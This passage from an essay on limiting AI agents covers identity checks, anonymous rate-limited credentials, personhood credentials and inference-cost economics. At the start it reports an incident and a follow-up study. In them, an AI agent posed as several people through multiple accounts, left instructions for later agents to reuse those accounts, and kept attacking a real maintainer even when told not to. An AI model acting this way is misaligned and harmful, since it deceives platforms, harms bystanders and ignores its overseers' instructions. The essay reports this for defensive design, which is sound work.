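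The usual limits wouldn't have stopped the agent either. It needed only a few accounts and a few comments, so a limit strict enough to block it would also have inconvenienced ordinary users. It relied on each account looking like a separate person. The agent also left instructions for reusing the accounts, and later agents found and used them, so GitHub would have counted several agents sharing an account as one user.

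Telling the agent to stop may not be enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. They edited the agent's summary of its work to include as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts. An instruction in the task itself might have worked better than one in a summary, but these results are a good reason for a service to enforce its limits outside the agent.

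### Counting against something scarce

The proposed remedy is to tie limits to something that is hard to get more of. Douceur's result implies that this requires somebody to vouch for identities, and the proposals differ mainly in who vouches and what they check.

A phone check is the cheapest to pass. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, a University of Cambridge project that tracks the market for fake accounts, found in 2025 that passing a platform's text-message check cost an average of 26 cents with a US number and $4.93 with a Japanese one. A payment check requires a card, but the card can be stolen, and one of the ShinyHunters criminals ran a shop that sold stolen card details. Payment details can still help a company link accounts to one another, as Anthropic did with DeepSeek's accounts.

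With device attestation, a chip in a phone or computer signs a statement that the device is genuine. Each additional identity then requires another device, as long as the service remembers which devices it has accepted.

The table shows what 24,000 identities would cost. The device price and the rent for a person's credential are assumptions.

| Counted against | Cost of one more | Cost of 24,000 |
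|---|---|---|
| Phone number, US | $0.26 | $6,240 |
| Phone number, Japan | $4.93 | $118,000 |
| Second-hand phone with attestation | $50 | $1.2 million |
| Person's credential, rented | $10 a month | $240,000 a month |

At one cent each, 16 million exchanges would cost $160,000, so the US phone check would add only 4% to the bill. Phones at $50 each would make the bill more than eight times as large, but only if the company still needed 24,000 of them. Each phone would add 7.5 cents per exchange if Anthropic banned the account after 670 exchanges, but a tenth of a cent if the account lasted for 50,000. Scarce identifiers therefore work best with quick detection, because each ban then forces the abuser to pay for a replacement.

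Some crawlers identify themselves with signing keys, and Cloudflare uses these signed identities to bill them. Anyone can generate a million keys, so the limit on identities comes from whoever decides which keys to register. Xu and Li point out that a signature proves who operates a client, but not that a language model is doing the work. It also doesn't show how many people the client serves.

### How an anonymous credential counts requests

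A phone number or passport identifies its owner, and few people want to show one to every website. Privacy Pass, which Davidson, Goldberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, instead uses single-use passes that don't identify the visitor. A visitor who completes a check, such as a CAPTCHA, receives a batch of passes to use in place of later checks. The issuer signs the passes without seeing them, so nobody can link a used pass to the moment it was issued. In Apple's version, Private Access Tokens, devices that Apple vouches for receive the passes.

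Each use takes a separate pass, so a busy client has to keep going back to the issuer. Anonymous rate-limited credentials, which Yun and Wood described in a draft internet standard, need to be issued only once. A site might use them to allow each device 100 requests a day.

1. **Issue.** The client picks a secret number, s, and sends it to the issuer in a scrambled form that hides it. The issuer checks the device, makes sure it hasn't already had a credential, and signs the scrambled number. It never learns s.
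2. **Spend.** For each request, the client picks a number i from 1 to 100 that it hasn't used that day. It computes a tag, G^(1/(s + i)), where G is a value that anyone can derive from the site's name and the date. It sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof, a proof that a statement is true that reveals nothing else. The statement is that the issuer signed s, that i is between 1 and 100, and that the tag comes from those two numbers.
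3. **Detect overuse.** The site checks the proof and stores the tag. On its 101st request, the client has to use some i again, which produces a tag that the site has already stored, and the site refuses the request. The client can't use 101, because the proof would fail, or switch to another secret, because the issuer hasn't signed one.

The site never learns the client's name, which credential it holds, or whether two requests with different tags came from the same client, so 500 requests with valid tags may have come from five clients or from 500. When a tag repeats, the site learns only that somebody tried to use the same number twice. *How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) proposed a harsher scheme in which using a number twice reveals who did it.

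The anonymity has drawbacks. A token bucket stores one or two numbers for each identifier, but here the site has to store every tag until the day ends. A million clients making 100 requests each would produce 3.3 gigabytes of tags, at about 33 bytes a tag. If the site runs on 20 machines, they have to share the list, or a client could use the same tag on all of them. The daily reset also makes this a fixed window, so a client can send 200 requests around midnight. The cryptography doesn't hide the client's IP address, which may identify the client anyway.

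If credentials are tied to devices, a person with ten devices still gets ten allowances. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues therefore proposed personhood credentials in a 2024 paper of that name. An issuer gives each person at most one, after a check such as an in-person visit or a review of a government document. The holder can prove to a website that they are a person without revealing who they are. They have a separate, fixed pseudonym on each site, so a site can enforce a limit or a ban but cannot track the holder across sites.

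If the project in the GitHub case had listened only to accounts with a personhood credential, the agent could have had at most one, borrowed from its operator, so it couldn't have posed as several people who agreed with each other. It could still have submitted the malicious code.

### Objections to limits tied to persons

Hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document, and others have one but no recent phone. Some have good reasons not to register with any authority. A site can reduce the harm by giving visitors without a credential a lower limit instead of refusing them, as Wikimedia does with clients known only by their IP address. That works for reading pages but not for voting, where the normal limit is one vote and a lower limit would be zero.

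Holders can also rent out or sell their credentials. In 2023, cryptocurrency news sites reported a black market in identities issued by Worldcoin, a company that scans people's irises to check that each person registers only once. Many people would probably rent out a credential for a few dollars a month, as some already do with their internet connection. At $10 a month, a credential that allows 100 requests a day costs a third of a cent per request. That is over 30 times the price of fetching a page through a cheap residential proxy, but a company that wants to copy a leading AI model could afford it.

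Issuers can make rental harder by having credentials expire and checking the holder's face at renewal. Owners also lose more from a ban if they can't get a replacement. But anonymity makes rental harder to detect, because a site can't see that one buyer is using 10,000 credentials. Anthropic found the fraudulent accounts by linking their traffic, and these credentials are designed to prevent such linking.

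The power of issuers may be the most serious problem. An issuer could refuse a credential to a dissident. It could also issue credentials to 10,000 invented people, and websites couldn't tell those credentials from real ones. If there are several issuers, a person refused by one can try another. But one person can also get a credential from each, unless the issuers compare their records, which would create something close to a single register.

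That register is also a surveillance risk, even if the credentials reveal nothing, because a database of passports or iris scans can leak. Defenders reply that websites already demand phone numbers and identity cards, which reveal more than an anonymous credential does. This argument holds as long as the credential replaces those checks, but once everybody has one, a government might find it easier to require real names as well. Device attestation raises similar fears about companies. In 2023, Google dropped a proposal to let websites check a visitor's browser and device, after critics said it would let a few companies decide which software people could use on the web.

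The last objection is that one person may lawfully run thousands of agents. If a researcher has 1,000 agents and a site allows each person 100 requests a day, each agent gets one request every ten days. Giving every agent its own allowance would restore the original problem, since new agents are far easier to create than new people. The site could sell extra requests to people who need them, or give organisations separate accounts under their legal names. Limits per person work best where extra identities do the damage, as with votes, reviews and free trials. They are less useful for preventing overload, because a million requests put the same load on a server whether one person or a thousand people send them.

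### Limits on whole populations of agents

If everyone can run agents, the total number of requests can be too large even when each person stays within a limit. A million people each running ten agents that make one request a minute would send ten million requests a minute.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems that would tie each agent to a person or company that is responsible for it, and give agents IDs that websites could check. It also suggests separate channels for agents' traffic. An operator could then slow all agents during a surge without slowing people, provided that agents couldn't easily get into the human channel.

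Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues worry more about what agents might do together. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), they argue that very general abilities could appear in a network of agents with different skills before any single model has them. They would confine agents to controlled markets in which every agent has an identity tied to its owner, a reputation to lose and limited contact with the outside economy. Circuit breakers would halt activity when it became dangerous, much as stock exchanges suspend trading in a crash.

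The UK test offers some support for this concern, because agents in separate runs shared accounts through public messages, and a limit on each agent wouldn't have covered what they did together. But a limit on the total, like MusicBrainz's overall cap, would also refuse people who did nothing wrong. An attacker could trip a circuit breaker on purpose to stop a competitor's agents. The breaker would also work only inside the market, and somebody running a model on their own machines could stay out of it.

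By late 2026, companies had built some of the parts needed to limit a whole population of agents. Privacy Pass has been an internet standard since 2024, and Apple's devices use it. Cloudflare verifies signed agents for the sites behind its network. Anthropic has tools to find coordinated activity across many accounts, shares signs of copying with other AI companies, and has tightened its checks on the student, start-up and security-research accounts that fraudsters exploited most. AISI is adding controls on what its test agents can reach online, and monitoring that can block them as they act. These systems can be used to identify an agent's operator or confirm that a device is genuine. Limiting a population would also require companies to combine their counts, because Anthropic can't see how many agents the same customer runs at OpenAI or on rented chips.

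## The price of running a model as a limit on agents

Someone has to pay for inference wherever a customer's agents run. How much this cost limits the agents depends on how fast it is falling and how much money each action earns.

### What a budget buys

The number of actions that somebody can afford is

actions = budget ÷ (price per model token × model tokens per action)

Both terms in the brackets vary a lot between models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, scores each one on tasks such as office work, programming and science. According to the company's *Meta*, updated in late November 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 and cost an average of $6.95 a task. Muse Ember scored 36 and cost 14 cents, about a fiftieth as much.

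Ember costs 7 cents per million tokens, averaged over stored input, new input and output. Prices across Meta's models differ by a factor of at most 10.7, so Wonder can't cost more than about 78 cents per million. If the two models use a similar mix of tokens, Wonder must also use at least 4.6 times as many tokens per task as Ember.

| | Muse Ember | Muse Wonder |
|---|---|---|
| Average price per million tokens | $0.07 | at most $0.78 |
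| Implied tokens per task | 2 million | at least 8.9 million |
| Cost per task | $0.14 | $6.95 |
| Tasks for $1,000 | 7,100 | 144 |

Ember takes about 4 minutes per task and Wonder takes 18. An agent working nonstop on tasks like these would cost about $2 an hour with Ember and $23 with Wonder.

### How fast the same ability gets cheaper

Epoch AI, a research group, measured how fast prices fell for a fixed level of ability, using models released up to February 2025. It started with a score on a standard test, such as the 33% that GPT-4 got on a set of PhD-level science questions. It then went through later models in order of release and kept each one that matched the score at a lower price than any before it. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of those prices, which gives a constant rate of decline.

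The lowest price of a model matching GPT-4's science score fell from $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 to 12 cents in December 2024. The fitted line falls 40-fold a year, while the first and last prices alone give a 27-fold annual fall.

Across six tests and several scores on each, the price of reaching a given score fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The highest rate seems to be for matching GPT-4o on the same science questions. It is extrapolated to a full year from four models released within seven months, during which the price fell from $7.50 to 12 cents.

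The study left out reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. These models use so many tokens that their price per token understates what they cost to run. Most of today's agents run on such models, so the study provides little evidence of what agents cost.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an admittedly rough estimate of the decline, at 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It also acknowledges that the earlier study was probably distorted by models trained to do well on the tests. In one of its examples, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

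*The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates that prices fall 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It cites another study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder set.

Prices fall much more slowly for customers who keep switching to the newest models. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that the price of economy models halves every 1.1 years (a decline of 47% a year) and the price of mid-range models halves every 1.55 years (36% a year). The models in each range keep improving, so these customers get more for their money but don't save much.

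Better hardware explains only part of the decline in prices. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, which alone would cut costs by about a third annually. The rest has to come from smaller models, shorter reasoning, better software or thinner profit margins. Epoch AI expects that models below some size will never make capable agents, so the decline may slow.

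### Why the bills still rise

A task can get more expensive while the price per token stays the same. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 cost about 26 cents a task. By September, it reported that version 1.3 cost 55 cents a task at the same token prices (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A budget of $1,000 therefore bought about 1,800 tasks instead of 3,800, though the tests may have changed slightly in between. The newer model was also better, scoring 61 instead of 51. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) describes the intermediate version as better at agentic work but more expensive per task.

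The philosopher Toby Ord expects this to persist. He argues that recent training methods improve models mainly by letting them make good use of longer outputs. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but longer outputs add a cost to every use. He has also examined the cost of running models on increasingly long test tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

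Epoch AI agrees that new abilities often start out expensive but doubts that they stay expensive. Ord's comparison covers only models that were the best available when released, so it leaves out the cheaper models that later match them. If costs fall tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it will cost $500 two years later. Both views fit the price data. Inference cost limits the use of the newest abilities for a year or two, but little after that.

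Running many agents at once raises the bill further. Peter Steinberger, who created the agent program OpenClaw and works at OpenAI, ran 100 coding agents for 30 days. According to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*, they used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests and cost $1.3 million, which OpenAI paid. Each request averaged about 79,000 tokens and 17 cents. Turning off a faster, more expensive mode would have cut the bill to about $300,000.

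Steinberger's colleagues at OpenAI also use a lot of inference. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher there was using over $600 of inference a day at list prices, and the top tenth over $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median near zero in February and at about $150 in June. OpenAI doesn't charge its staff list prices, so their usage shows what people do when they don't have to economise.

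Total spending on inference is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, so it rises whenever use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites evidence suggesting that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year. If the average price halves over the same year, spending grows fivefold. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing, including training, is growing fourfold a year. Customers have evidently responded to lower prices by using far more tokens.

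### What agents cost compared with people

No one will pay more to run an agent than it would cost to hire a person who could do the same work. METR (2026) compared the cost of agents and people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that a 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour.

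METR then started six agents from a record that was set in March 2026 and plotted their progress against their spending. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero, because their apparent gains were random variation in the timing. The best models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made real improvements and had horizons of up to $3,000.

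The agents stopped finding improvements long before they ran out of money, so a lower price wouldn't have helped them much. In most runs, 70–90% of the cost was for experiments rather than tokens. METR's estimate of the cost of human labor is very uncertain, and stronger models have come out since. But if the same pattern holds elsewhere, inference cost does little to limit agents on small jobs, where they are already cheaper than people.

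### When an attempt pays

Inference cost deters an abuser only if it exceeds what the attempt is worth. Most attempts at fraud, persuasion or hacking fail, so an attempt is worth the value of a success multiplied by the chance of success. The break-even success rate is therefore

cost per attempt ÷ value of a success

The table applies this to a cheap model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and an expensive one, Muse Spark 1.3. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is listed at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026). Muse Spark 1.3 is $1.25 and $4.25. The token counts are assumptions, and the costs leave out discounts for stored input, which would make long tasks cheaper.

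| Action | Tokens read and written | Cost per attempt, cheap model / expensive model | Value of a success | Break-even rate, cheap model / expensive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a page for bulk collection | 5,000 and 200 | 0.075 cents / 0.71 cents | 0.024 cents | over 100% / over 100% |
| Sending a personalised sales email | 10,000 and 1,000 | 0.17 cents / 1.7 cents | $50 | 1 in 30,000 / 1 in 3,000 |
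| Applying for a two-day programming contract | 200,000 and 50,000 | 4 cents / 46 cents | $2,400 | 1 in 58,000 / 1 in 5,200 |
| Probing a company's software for a way in | 20 million and 200,000 | $2.85 / $26 | $4,600 | 1 in 1,600 / 1 in 180 |

Reading a page with even the cheap model costs three times what Reddit charged for an API call in 2023, which is taken here as the value of a page. A company that wants text in bulk will therefore use a plain script and keep the model for pages that need judgement. If model prices fall fivefold in a year, reading a page with the cheap model will cost less than Reddit's charge.

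Laurie and Clayton value a mortgage lead at $50 and estimate that spam produces one sale per 33,000 emails. At that rate, a spammer who used a cheap model to write each email separately would nearly break even, spending about $55 on inference to earn $50. If one email in 1,000 succeeded, $1.67 of inference would bring in $50. The spammer also has to pay for addresses and accounts, and those costs might matter more than the cost of the model.

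The contract value is based on METR's figure for 16 hours of programming and assumes that an agent would do the work for very little money. A price of 4 cents an attempt discourages nobody. The scarce resource is application reviewers' time, which a per-person quota like NIH's protects better than any plausible inference price.

The last row is the least certain. It assumes 250 requests, each the average size for Steinberger's agents, and a break-in that yields a key to somebody's AI account. It also assumes that the thief resells one day's access for $4,600, a tenth of the $46,000 that Sysdig estimated a day's misuse could cost the victim. The expensive model costs nine times as much per attempt as the cheap one, so it is worth using only if it succeeds more than nine times as often. It might do so against hard targets, where a weak model could fail every time.

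### Who doesn't pay the price

For subscribers on a flat fee, the plan's usage limit restricts agents more than the price does. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* puts the cost of each of Steinberger's agents at about $13,000 a month, or $3,000 without the faster mode, and a $200 plan covers only a small part of either sum. Price doesn't limit someone using a stolen key, because they don't pay for the usage.

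Downloadable models also remove the provider's control. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a 167-gigabyte file that anyone can copy. Someone who runs it on their own machines needs no account, and nobody can limit their requests, detect their misuse or cut them off.

Many companies already use such models. In November 2026, The Record's "US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen" described a report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. They found that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese downloadable models because the models were cheap, effective and easy to customise. The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. That might reduce the security risks they worry about, but it wouldn't limit what anyone else does with a copy.

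The best downloadable models are somewhat behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the gap at four months in June. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months in October. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home graphics card trailed the best by a year or less. If these gaps persist, a provider can limit access to a new ability for about half a year before people can get something similar without those limits.

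Computing still costs money, but it costs much less per token for someone who runs many agents, because the chips have to load the model's weights from memory for every step, however many agents share that step. In Epoch AI's simplified calculation for a rack of 72 chips, serving 870 users at once produces about six times as many tokens a second as serving 100. A hobbyist with one agent therefore pays more per token than a company with a thousand, whereas a throttle on bulk use should make the company pay more.

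### How many agents the chips could run

Even a free model needs chips to run, and the world's supply of chips is limited. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce if all 3.4 million sold by the end of 2025 ran Kimi K2.6, a large downloadable model. It treated 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed users would accept, so dividing its totals by 35 gives the number of agents that could write at once.

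| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Total output tokens a second | Agents at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

The first row describes ordinary chatbot use. Coding requests average about 25,000 tokens of input, and long sessions can reach several hundred thousand, so the lower two rows fit agents better.

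These chips made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated in November that the capacity to run agents had also grown 4.6-fold in a year. If the other chips run models equally well, the world's AI chips could together run about 160 million to 2 billion agents by the end of 2026. This assumes that nobody uses the chips for training or any other work, so the real limit is lower. A smaller model would raise the limit, as would agents that spend much of their time waiting for web pages to load.

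Actual use was far below capacity when Epoch AI made its estimate in May. Epoch AI cites about 5 billion tokens a second for all providers together, including input. Each of Steinberger's agents processed about 2,300 tokens a second, so total use was equivalent to about 2 million such agents.

Electricity is a smaller constraint than chips. At the start of 2026, the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Divided among the 36 million long-session agents those chips could have run, that is about 280 watts each, or 67 cents of electricity a day at an assumed 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. The Muse Ember agent that costs $2 an hour at list prices would cost $48 a day.

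Demand may soon catch up with the supply of computing, because demand is growing about tenfold a year and supply only 3.4-fold. Epoch AI expects large models to get more expensive as a result, and everyday users to move to smaller ones. A shortage would limit the total number of agents more firmly than any website or AI company can. But somebody who wants 10,000 agents to flood a website needs less than a hundredth of a percent of the capacity estimated for the end of 2026. If a shortage raises prices, it will stop people who get little value from each action, many of them students and volunteers rather than abusers.
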